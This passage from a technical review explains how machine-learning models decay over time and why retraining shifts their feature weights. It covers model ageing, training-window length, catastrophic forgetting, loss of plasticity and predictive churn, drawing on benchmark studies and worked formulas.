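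The third task was to sort abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, from 2000 to 2025, into seven subjects. All the network types trained for the task had an AUC of about 0.97 or 0.98 when new and lost around 0.03, so the choice of type hardly mattered. Stability depends on the task as well as the model, since DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained network, was the most stable model on the Amazon reviews but lost 0.065 on the arXiv abstracts, the second-largest decay on this task.

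Xiong and colleagues show with medical data that a model that decays little does not necessarily perform well. They tested models from Boston on patient records from Duke, a second medical centre. The method that decayed least over eight years, losing 1.77%, also had the lowest worst-case AUC, 0.731, so a hospital that chose its model by decay alone would have picked it.

### Harder data or an outdated model?

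Decay, like the relative error that Vela and colleagues used, also rises when the later data are harder for every model. The same ambiguity affects *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), an influential earlier benchmark with five datasets for six tasks: yearbook portraits, satellite images, news headlines, preprint titles, and hospital readmissions and deaths. With ordinary training, accuracy on the portraits fell from 98.0% on held-out data from before 1970 to 79.5% on later years, while accuracy on the satellite images fell only from 58.1% to 54.1%.

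Yao and colleagues found an average drop of 20%, and none of the 12 alternative methods they tested was consistently more robust than ordinary training. They selected datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so the 20% is not an estimate for models in general. For ordinary training, the six published drops average about 15%. Yao and colleagues attributed the drops to distribution shift, not to differences in difficulty.

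Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, dispute that reading for part of the data. Their basic measure is the *temporal transfer ratio*:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, and A(τ, τ) is the accuracy of the same method trained on data from τ. The ratio A(t, τ)/A(τ, τ) compares the old model with a fresh one, as in the previous section. It stays near 1 if the new data are just harder for both models. Any value above 1 counts as 1.

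The *temporal adaptation score* applies the same idea to average accuracy over several future periods. One method's accuracy on the yearbook portraits around 1970 was about 99% in the training period and 77% afterwards, but its adaptation score was close to 90%. Fresh models must therefore have averaged about 86% on those later years. Roughly 13 points of the 22-point gap came from harder portraits and 9 from the model being out of date.

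A model can have a high adaptation score without being accurate. One that guesses is right half the time in every year, so its score is a perfect 1. Each method is also compared with a fresh version of itself, which favours methods that learn little from fresh data. On the satellite images, a method called Synaptic Intelligence had a better adaptation score than plain incremental updating (80.1% against 75.9%) but was slightly less accurate on future years (26.8% against 27.1%).

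Iovine and colleagues add two measures of time. One, the *stability horizon*, is how long the transfer ratio stays above a chosen threshold. It averaged 5.1 years on the satellite images with plain incremental updating. But the threshold was only 0.6, so a model that had lost a third of the fresh model's accuracy still counted as stable.

The *drift horizon* is the time until accumulated changes in accuracy pass a set threshold. It averaged 6.0 to 6.7 years for all six methods. Iovine and colleagues interpret this as a common limit to adaptation, but it more probably reflects the length of the test, which was six years. A model that never crossed the threshold received a value of seven, and with incremental updating, eight of the ten models never crossed it. The drift horizon also compares a model with its own starting accuracy, so it doesn't separate ageing from difficulty.

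### Tabular data and time series

Most business and hospital records are tables, with one row per case. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) gathered eight industrial datasets on subjects such as house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. When they tested models on later data instead of randomly chosen rows, the ranking of the methods changed and XGBoost's lead shrank. Boosted trees and fairly simple neural networks did best.

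Retrieval-based models did worse than they had on older benchmarks. These models find past rows that resemble a new case and base the prediction on those rows' outcomes. The weakness, as *TabDivER* (2026) describes it, is that a very similar row may date from before the relation between inputs and outcome changed. For example, if a hospital has since hired more doctors, old visits with the same queue will show longer waits than patients now face.

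Some of that weakness came from how the models were trained. Rubachev and colleagues set aside the newest data before the cutoff to choose between versions of each model, so the models never learned from them. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, trained on the newest data and used older data to choose between versions. Scores improved by 2.2% on average across 11 methods. In a separate test of three methods, closing the gap between the training data and the cutoff helped the retrieval-based one most. The top method also changed under the new procedure, from TabM, a set of neural networks whose predictions are averaged, to the tree-based CatBoost.

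Linear models can continue a trend, but this helped little on these datasets. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) reports an average rank of 18.3 for the linear model on later data, against 6.4 for XGBoost and 4.4 for CatBoost. The ranks measure accuracy after the cutoff, not how much each model declined, so the linear model's poor fit from the start could explain the result.

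The effect of dataset size can also be mistaken for an effect of time. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets, including *tabular foundation models*, which are pretrained on many tables and take a new dataset's training rows as input. These models did worse than older methods on tasks that required predicting later cases. But 57% of those tasks had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models did poorly on large datasets of any kind. Once the analysis allowed for size, the effect of time was no longer significant. Several of the paper's authors work for Prior Labs, which develops such models.

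*LiveHouse-TS* (2026) tests pretrained forecasting models on new observations as they arrive. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 lead on fixed test sets but ranked near the bottom of these models for stability. Moirai-2.0 ranked first for both stability and live accuracy. Toto-1.0's performance swung widely, but it still ranked second for live accuracy, ahead of most of the steadier models.

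## Why do feature weights move when a model is retrained?

A model retrained on newer data usually has different feature weights, and people often interpret the difference as a change in the world. Vela and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to three months of hospital patients' waiting times, then moved the three-month window along the calendar and refitted the model at each position. The weights for age and gender changed in size and even in sign. Depending on the training dates, a higher age increased the predicted waiting time, reduced it or made no difference.

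Four things can move a model's feature weights when it is retrained: a real change in how the outcome depends on the input, noise from a small sample, a change in something that isn't among the model's inputs, and a training method that quickly discounts old data. The weights alone don't show which of these caused the change.

### A real change in the relation

In the first section's example, the true effect of each child in the queue falls from 1.2 minutes to 0.7. Retraining moves the weight toward 0.7 only as fast as new data replace the old. If a snapshot had equal numbers of similar visits from before and after the change, the weight would be about 0.95, which is wrong for both periods.

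Fitting a model to a shorter snapshot of data makes its weights follow real changes sooner, but also makes them noisier. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows this on simulated economic data, where the true weight moves and is known. With a window of 40 observations, the estimated weight moved erratically. With 160, it was smooth but reached the true value only after a long delay. A window of 80 was the best compromise of the three. *NOMADD* (2026) uses both long and short snapshots, fitting one model to all past periods and a separate model to each period. The separate models are noisier but show the drift.

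A linear weight can also move when the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed. Suppose the outcome is always the square of the input. The best straight line has a slope of 2 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a slope of 6 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 4. This change in the inputs is called covariate shift, and it moves the weight because a straight line only approximates the curve.

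### Noise from a small sample

Two snapshots from an unchanging world still contain different cases, so they give different weights. In a linear regression with two features, the standard error of a weight (its typical distance from the true value) is

SE = σ / (s · √(n(1 − r²)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome, s the standard deviation of the feature, n the number of cases and r the correlation between the two features. With 200 cases, σ and s both equal to 1, and a true weight of 0.1, the standard error is 0.07 when the features are uncorrelated, and the estimated weight is negative in about 8% of fits. Raising the correlation to 0.95 increases the standard error to 0.23, and the estimated weight is then negative in about a third of fits.

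When two features almost always rise and fall together, the data give a good estimate of their combined effect but a poor one of each feature's share. In this example, the standard error is only 0.07 for the sum of the two weights but 0.45 for their difference. Retraining therefore has little effect on the forecast for an ordinary case, in which both features are high or both are low. Forecasts for the few cases with one feature high and the other low can change a great deal. These changes are one source of the flips in individual predictions that the next section covers.

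Ridge regression, the method that produced the changing weights for age and gender, reduces this noise by penalizing large weights. With a penalty of 10 times the sum of the squared weights, the standard error of 0.23 would fall to about 0.12. But the penalty also introduces some systematic error, because it pulls the weights of correlated features towards each other.

Noise is the likely explanation in one example from finance. *Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025) compares two methods of forecasting quantiles, the levels that a series stays below with a given probability. Both methods used the same rolling window of 200 observations, starting in October 2008. One method's coefficients were very stable, while the other's changed drastically from one window to the next. Because both methods used the same data, a change in the markets probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper attributes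 the second method's instability to scarce data, partly because simulations had already shown the same weakness.

Feature importance can change even without new data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied models refitted to the same data with a different random seed. They ranked features using SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, and averaged the results over many cases. The rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets.

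The mechanism is easiest to follow in boosted trees, which add one small tree at a time to correct the remaining errors. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree uses one of them by chance. Once that feature has accounted for the shared information, the other adds little. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised analysis, the first feature is 1/(1 − r²) times as important as the second, where r is the correlation between them. That is about ten times at a correlation of 0.95, although real models needed a correction to this formula. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse which feature is more important. In lending data, income and debt-to-income ratio often have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85, so the main reason a lender gives for refusing a loan could depend on the seed.

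Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to a single model, stable across refits and complete (without ties). They propose averaging the importance values of at least 25 models trained with different seeds, which cut the rate of reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. Averaging over seeds does not remove the noise in the data snapshot, because all the models learn from the same cases.

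Noise is also a reason not to retrain on a fixed schedule. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), which tests network traffic classifiers, warns that retraining often when the data has not changed significantly can fit a model to unstable features while barely improving its accuracy.

### A change in something the model doesn't measure

Suppose the outcome depends on a recorded input x and an unrecorded one z, and that z is itself related to x:

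y = b·x + c·z + noise

z = d·x + noise

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (b + c·d)·x + noise

A regression of y on x alone therefore estimates b + c·d. The weight of x includes part of the effect of z, so it changes whenever d does, even if b and c stay the same.

In a hypothetical clinic, x is a patient's age and z is how busy the clinic is at the appointment time, both on standardised scales. Older patients take longer to prepare for an examination, so b = 0.5, and a busier clinic means a longer wait, so c = 1. At first, older patients are slightly more likely to come at busy times, so d = 0.2. The fitted weight of age is 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.7. The clinic then starts booking older patients into quiet afternoons, and d falls to −0.8. The weight becomes 0.5 + 1 × (−0.8) = −0.3.

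The negative weight is correct for forecasting, because older patients now wait less on average. But it does not describe the effect of age itself, since each step up in age still adds 0.5 to the wait among patients who come at equally busy times. If the clinic recorded how busy it was and the model used this as a second input, the weight of age would be 0.5 in both periods, apart from noise.

A feature weight therefore describes how forecasts should differ between cases with different values of x, given the other inputs in the model and the circumstances in which the data arose. It does not measure the causal effect of x. The weight on age, for example, can change sign because a booking rule changed or because age now affects waits differently. The same holds for importance rankings from more complicated models.

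In the first section's terms, the booking rule is a hidden context, and the change it causes in P(y∣x) is concept drift. Retraining makes the forecasts accurate again, but the new weight stays correct only while the clinic keeps the rule.

### The short memory of incremental updating

Many incremental methods use a *forgetting factor*, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the influence of every earlier case each time a new case arrives. With a factor of 0.99, the influence of all cases adds up to

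1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

so the method has a memory of about 100 cases. A case that arrived 100 cases ago has 37% of the influence of the newest, and one that arrived 460 cases ago has about 1%. The fading is smoother than the hard edge of a rolling window, where, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* points out, the estimate jumps whenever an influential observation enters or leaves.

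If a model has a short memory, the noise in its weights never averages out. With a factor of 0.99, the weights are about as noisy as weights fitted to 200 equally influential cases. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95, the weight of 0.1 would be negative about a third of the time, however many years the model had been running. Retraining on 20,000 stored cases would cut the standard error from 0.23 to 0.02, and the weight would almost never be negative.

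The updating rule in the first section also discounts older data, although it has no explicit forgetting factor. One child's wait moved the weight from 1.20 to 1.14, which is 8% of the way to 0.50, the weight that would have fitted that child exactly. For a queue of 20, the rule's forgetting factor is therefore 0.92 and its memory is 12 or 13 children. A smaller step would lengthen the memory, but the weight would take longer to adjust to a real change.

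Haug, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Model Inherent Variable Importance for Stable Online Feature Selection*, address this trade-off for systems that choose which features to use as data arrive. Their method estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coefficient, updates both in small steps, and gives each feature the score

(μ² − λₛσ²) / 2λᵣ

where λₛ sets the penalty for uncertainty and λᵣ keeps the scores small. With λₛ = 1, a coefficient of 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.23 has a negative score, while one with an uncertainty of 0.07 has a positive score. A larger λₛ makes the choice of features more stable but slower to adapt to drift. Haug and colleagues also prove that the ranking eventually settles if the relation between inputs and outcome stops changing. Their proof assumes that the updating steps converge, which steps of constant size generally don't do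 when the data are noisy.

### Phase portraits and the language of chaos

To study how weights move, Vela and colleagues drew what they call *phase portraits*. Each refitted model is a point whose coordinates are its feature importance values, and a line joins the points in order of training date. One portrait uses two features, and another uses principal component analysis to reduce all the features to the two dimensions along which the points vary most.

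In the compressed portrait, the path stays in one cluster of points for a while and then moves quickly to another. Vela and colleagues describe the clusters as attractors and see "elements of dynamic chaos" in the pattern. They also point to a roughly circular path in the two-feature portrait, with another attractor near its centre. They suggest treating models that change over time as dynamical systems.

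When a ridge regression is refitted each month, the weights for June are calculated from the data in June's window and would be the same whatever May's weights had been. The concepts of attractors and chaos therefore don't apply to the series of weights, because both require a rule by which the present state leads to the next one. An attractor is a set of states towards which a system evolves, and in a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly. The hospital itself may have such dynamics, but a plot of fitted weights is weak evidence for them.

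Overlap between training windows is enough to make feature weights change smoothly from one retraining to the next. If a 90-day window moves forward by one day, 89 of its 90 days stay the same. *Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012) identifies this overlap as the statistical flaw of rolling regression, which treats neighbouring windows as if they shared no observations.

If the true weight is constant and the noise is independent from day to day, the errors of two estimates made k days apart have a correlation of 1 − k/90, which is 0.99 after one day, 0.67 after 30 days and zero after 90. The estimate typically moves by 15% of its standard error from one day to the next, and by 140% between two windows that share no data. It therefore wanders widely in small steps even though the true weight stays the same.

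Such a path will also seem to have clusters. Points from neighbouring dates lie close together because their windows share most of their data, so the path appears to stay in one region before it moves to the next. Principal component analysis can add structure of its own. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of the patterns inside neural networks, discusses "phantom oscillations", waves that this analysis can show in data that contain no oscillation. Noise can cause them, and so can the smoothness over time that overlapping windows guarantee. Two such waves plotted against each other make a curve or a loop.

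Seasons could also make the weights move in a yearly cycle, because a three-month window covers roughly one season at a time. For example, if older patients avoid early appointments in winter, the weight of age might rise and fall each year, returning to where it began. This pattern would be real and useful, but it would not be chaos.

The way to separate these explanations is to repeat the analysis on simulated data in which the weights are constant:

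1. Fit one ridge regression to the whole period and keep its weights.
2. Leave every patient's inputs and dates as they are, but replace the actual wait with the model's forecast plus noise. Draw the noise from the model's own errors, in blocks of consecutive days, so that it keeps its short-term correlation.
3. Refit the model to the simulated waits with the same sliding window, penalty and scaling, and draw the phase portrait.
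4. Repeat this several hundred times, and count how often the simulated weights change sign as many times, range as widely and cluster as tightly as the real ones.

If many of the simulated paths resemble the real one, noise and overlap are enough to explain why the weights moved. If hardly any do, something else moved them, though it could still be an omitted variable. To allow for nonlinear relationships, a second version of the test could simulate the waits from a random forest fitted to the whole period. Vela and colleagues report no such control, so the sign changes in the weights for age and gender do not show that either variable's effect on waiting changed.

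They also recommend excluding the features whose importance is most erratic. That can help, but a useful feature may have an erratic weight just because it is correlated with another. Testing each version of the model on later data is a better way to choose which features to drop.

### How stable importance is in newer studies

Most newer studies track importance rankings instead of individual weights. They usually compare two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

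*Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (Khazane, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) measured how the importance of the top 100 features changed across retraining in each of three recommendation models at Meta.

| Model | Rank correlation after 1 month | After 2 months | Top 100 changed after 1 month | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (medium) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 9.5% | 21.2% |
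| 2 (large) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 11.8% | 34.1% |
| 3 (small) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 8.9% | 20.5% |

Khazane and colleagues call the one-month rankings highly stable and say such models are usually replaced more than once a month. But in the largest model, a third of the top 100 features changed within two months. Some of this change is probably measurement noise, because they estimated importance with a sampling method that varied more between repetitions than their main one. If the noise were independent each time, it alone would lower the correlation equally after one month and after two. The correlation was lower after two months, which suggests a real change, unless snapshots one month apart also shared more data than those two months apart. Retraining on the same data with another seed would have shown how much of the change was noise.

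Feature importance was less stable in a study of Dutch trains. In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) predicted which connections between stations would have many delays in a given month. They trained a new XGBoost model on each month from 2019 to 2024 and compared the importance rankings across 71 pairs of consecutive months. Their measure was Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it.

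For models that used only operational features, such as recent traffic, τ averaged 0.83, so about 92% of pairs kept their order. Rankings of weather features were much less stable, and at times the order reversed. The same was true of features based on how heavily trains used each connection, where agreement between months was statistically significant in only 12 of the 71 comparisons.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the inputs had shifted, to separate drift from training noise. The distributions of weather features changed significantly in 85% of month-to-month comparisons, but those of connection features changed in only 1.4%. They conclude that the unstable ranking of the connection features was mostly noise. This is plausible, but the significance count is weak support because it depends on the number of features. With only four features, even an identical ranking in both months would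 not be significant at the usual 5% level. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that the relation between inputs and delays could change even if the inputs are stable.

Within a single month, soil temperature hardly differs between stations in a small country, so s in the formula for the standard error is small and one month of data gives an imprecise estimate of the effect of temperature. Temperature differs a lot between months, but the training data for a one-month model don't include those differences. Weather features alone gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for delayed and other connections) of 0.573 within the training month and 0.501, no better than guessing, in later months. Adding weather to the other features raised the score from 0.624 to 0.634 within the training month but lowered it from 0.582 to 0.565 in later months. Here, dropping the features with erratic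 importance did help in later months. However, all these scores are low, so the importance rankings come from models that had learned little.

Other feature rankings barely move even when the data shift strongly. In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that predicts the pressure difference across an air preheater in a power plant. The network was trained on January data and failed in April, after all its inputs and the correlations between them had shifted. After updates by three different methods, the same temperature remained the most important input and the order of the leading features was nearly the same, though the sizes of their contributions varied. A second temperature briefly ranked first while data from the new conditions were scarce, but fell back once more data arrived. This is consistent with sampling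 noise, although Ashraf and colleagues interpret it as the network compensating for missing information. The updates also started from the old network's parameters, which may explain part of the stability.

The highest correlation comes from a model that was not retrained. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained an XGBoost model on loans from 2007 to 2016, then ranked its 18 features by importance for loans from 2017 and again for loans from 2018. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996, which means that only two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places. The ranking was this stable even though the inputs had drifted, most of all the share of available credit that borrowers were using. Because the model was frozen, only the inputs could change the ranking, so the result doesn't show what retraining would have done to it.

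A frozen model's ranking of feature importance can also change over time. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), Ozechi studied an isolation forest, a method that flags unusual card transactions by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. Between 54% and 70% of the model's 376 inputs had shifted significantly in each of four later periods, but tests found no change in how fraud depended on the inputs. The model's importance rankings in neighbouring periods had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83.

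Ozechi also found that old explanations were still informative about newly trained models, but less accurate than fresh ones. He replaced the five features that an explanation listed as most important with their typical values and measured how much the new model's score changed. Replacing features from old explanations changed the score 72 to 77% as much as replacing those from fresh ones, and about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing randomly chosen features. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not widen over the four periods.

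An isolation forest is trained without fraud labels. It models only which transactions are unusual, so its explanations can be expected to change when the inputs change, even if the relation between inputs and fraud stays the same. A supervised fraud model might behave differently. Monitoring feature importance in a live system therefore requires knowing whether the model was retrained and what it was trained to predict.

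### Fixed weights and moving inputs

Features can also change while the weights stay fixed. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) measured how much each feature contributes to the decline in performance of an Android malware detector that is not retrained, in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*. The detector is linear. Each feature is 1 if an app has a given property and 0 if not. The detector adds up the weights of the properties present, plus a constant, and classifies the app as malware if the total is zero or more.

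The average score of malicious apps at time t is therefore the sum, over all features, of the weight wⱼ times the share of malicious apps that have feature j at that time, plus the constant. The weights don't change, so the average score changes at a rate of

Σ wⱼ · mⱼ

where mⱼ is the trend in feature j's share, estimated by fitting a straight line to its monthly values. Angioni and colleagues call the product wⱼ · mⱼ the feature's *T-stability*. A large negative value means that the feature is pulling the scores of malicious apps down towards those of legitimate ones.

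| Feature of the app | Weight | Monthly trend among malware | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the address www.google.com | −0.437 | +0.049 | −0.021 |
| Reacts when another app is installed | +0.703 | −0.032 | −0.022 |
| Reacts when the user unlocks the phone | +0.803 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Uses the DES cipher | +0.489 | −0.018 | −0.009 |

The first feature is typical of legitimate apps, but it became more common in malware by about five percentage points a month. The others are typical of malware, but they became rarer. Angioni and colleagues suggest that malware writers were adding harmless-looking elements and dropping suspicious ones. None of these weights is a causal effect either. A link to Google, for example, does not make an app safe.

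About 100 of the 465,608 features accounted for most of the predicted decline. Angioni and colleagues retrained the detector on the same 2014 data with a limit on the size of those features' weights, then tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The original detector caught 76.4% of malware at first but 28.8% in month 16. With a limit of 0.2, the detector started below 70% and mostly caught between 50 and 60%, before falling to 35.8% in month 22. With a looser limit of 0.8, it caught 69.4% at first and 43.2% in month 22. Limiting the weights therefore reduced early detection but slowed the decline.

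A team can do this calculation before release because it needs only the training data. But it assumes that trends continue in a straight line, which they can't do for long. At 4.9 percentage points a month, the share of malware that contains Google's address would grow by an impossible 117 points in two years. The measure also applies only to linear models. Angioni and colleagues caution that it may not capture the real drift in Android apps, because it depends on a classifier trained on one dataset.

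## Can more training data make a model worse or more erratic?

A larger snapshot makes a model's weights less noisy, as the previous section showed. But extra data can be out of date or come from a misleading source. And even when new data improve a model on average, they can change many of its individual answers.

### How far back to train

The choice is easiest to analyse for an average that changes slowly, such as the average wait at a hospital. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) work through this case in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. Suppose one observation arrives per period, its noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the true average moves by at most D from one period to the next. The estimate is the mean of the last k observations.

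The oldest of these observations is k − 1 periods old, so outdated data can push the estimate off by at most (k − 1)D. Noise adds a typical error of 1/√k. The total error is therefore at most about

(k − 1)D + 1/√k

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative, D − 1/(2k^(3/2)), to zero gives the best window:

k = (2D)^(−2/3)

With D = 0.001, the best window is about 63 periods.

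| Window (k) | Error from outdated data | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.316 | 0.325 |
| 63 | 0.062 | 0.126 | 0.188 |
| 500 | 0.499 | 0.045 | 0.544 |

Increasing the window from 63 observations to 500 almost triples the bound on the error. If the average drifts eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, because its length is proportional to D to the power of −2/3. The smallest achievable bound then doubles, because it grows with the cube root of D.

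The bound is cautious. If the average drifts steadily in one direction, the typical observation is only half as outdated as the oldest one, and the best window lengthens from 63 periods to 100. With 1,000 observations per period instead of one, noise shrinks so much that the 63-period window falls to about 6. So a small hospital, or a model of a rare outcome, needs a longer history than a large website. This may be why Xiong and colleagues' suicide-attempt models lost less accuracy with age when trained on all past records than when trained on only the latest year.

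After a single sudden change, the best window starts at the change. In practice nobody knows D or the date of every change, so Han and colleagues developed a method for choosing the window based on the data. The section on testing before release covers this method.

### Data from another source

Adding data can make a model worse even when the data is recent and accurate. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. The nine labels were seven individual diseases, any of the seven, and no finding. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on the first hospital's images with one trained on images from both. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals.

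The researchers measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Their score, *worst-group accuracy*, was the lowest of the four results. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this score in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When they kept the number of training images constant, the score fell in 51% of settings.

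They attribute the harm to a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data that doesn't reflect a real connection. In one dataset 6.8% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and in another 1.3%. In the pooled data, an image from the first hospital is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from the second, so recognising the hospital helps to predict the disease. A network can easily learn to recognise the hospital. An 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an image was enough to tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. But a network that relies on the hospital will miss sick patients where the disease is rare and raise false alarms where it is common.

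The results mostly fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the groups whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others. But some of the harm may have a simpler cause. Adding a hospital where few patients have the disease lowers the disease rate in the training data, which makes a network less likely to diagnose the disease at any hospital. Compton and colleagues found that adding data did the most harm when the second hospital had less disease than the first, which both explanations predict.

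One remedy is to discard healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates match. This improved the score in 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital had hurt, but only 33 of these then beat training on one hospital. Balancing also made the network worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped, probably because it threw away data.

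The same problem could arise within one hospital over time. If it replaced its X-ray machine shortly before an outbreak, images from the new machine would show disease more often. A network retrained on both periods could then learn to predict disease from signs of the machine. This differs from concept drift because the disease can look the same throughout, and the misleading pattern comes from combining the two periods in the training data.

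### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining on all the data sometimes takes too much computation. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. Updating the model incrementally avoids this, but it can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a neural network on new data damages what it learned before. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces the idea to work published in 1989.

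A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose that in all the old cases both inputs are 1 and the outcome is 2. A model with both weights equal to 1 predicts these cases perfectly. In the new cases, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the outcome is 0, but the model predicts 1. Since x₂ is 0, an update can correct the error only by changing w₁, which falls from 1 to 0. The model now predicts the new cases correctly, but its prediction for the old cases has dropped from 2 to 1.

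Weights of 0 and 2 would fit both kinds of case, and training on all the data together would find them. The old cases still have an outcome of 2, so the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed. Under concept drift, the old outcomes would no longer be correct, and the model should stop fitting them.

The effect can be severe in larger networks. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes a network that learned 18 tasks in sequence and fell to near chance on most of the earlier ones. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) reports that forgetting is worse when the inputs change suddenly. The guide's remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored old cases into each update. Other methods penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data, which avoids the need to keep old records. Either approach can preserve outdated relations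 as well as valid ones, so replay, like a training window, requires a decision about how far back the data should go.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls the opposite failure "catastrophic memorizing", in which a model holds on to outdated facts. The paper tested language models by teaching them 500 changed facts at a time and checking whether they still knew facts that had stayed the same. With most methods that adjust a model's weights, knowledge of one kind of fact improved as knowledge of the other got worse.

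A model that becomes less accurate on old cases may still retain what it learned about them. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, earlier studies restored abilities that seemed lost by rewording the request to a language model or by training briefly on a few old examples. A team that sees forgetting after an update can try this brief retraining before rebuilding the model. It should also check the results for different groups of people, since forgetting can affect them unequally, as the next section explains.

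### Loss of plasticity

Incremental updating can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The network classified up to 88% of new images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

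In a second experiment, they taught a network 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time and continuing to train on the old ones. The task becomes harder as kinds are added, so they compared this network with one trained from scratch on the same images at each stage. The updated network was ahead at first but fell behind after 40 kinds and ended with 5% lower accuracy.

A change in the world would affect the fresh network too, so the gap between the two networks comes from the updated network's training history. Retraining from scratch each time avoids both loss of plasticity and catastrophic forgetting.

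Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the affected networks had become inactive. They prevented the decline by resetting a few little-used units at each step. A penalty on large weights often helped too. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects the problem to growing weights, because an update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less. Raising the learning rate (the size of the updates) can restore some of the lost ability.

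Later work suggests that the original tests exaggerate the danger for most applications. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, had a network memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced all the labels. When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance level after 50 rounds. When they blended each set of labels gradually into the next, the network kept most of its ability to learn, declining slightly after round 35. Random labels are also an extreme case, because nothing learned in one round helps in the next. In another test, which shuffled the pixels of the images but kept the true labels, accuracy on new images fell by only about 10% over 100 rounds.

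Gradual change does not remove the problem entirely. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually became slower at this, although the effect was fairly small and larger models lasted longer. The number of training blocks before the decline began, each of 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), was roughly

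T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

They also trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too. One model's ability to learn Vietnamese fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated. Rotating the languages therefore sped up the loss in that model but did not cause all of it. None of the measures they tracked, including inactive units and weight size, consistently matched the start of the decline, so its cause remains uncertain.

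### Predictive churn

A retrained model can be at least as accurate as its predecessor and still give many people a different answer. *Predictive churn* is the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different predictions.

Error rates set an upper limit on churn. When two models disagree about a case, they can't both be right, so at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement is therefore an error by one model or the other, and the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates:

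churn ≤ error₁ + error₂

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of cases. Churn reaches that maximum if they never make a mistake on the same case, and is zero if their mistakes are identical. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. Its churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many answers will change.

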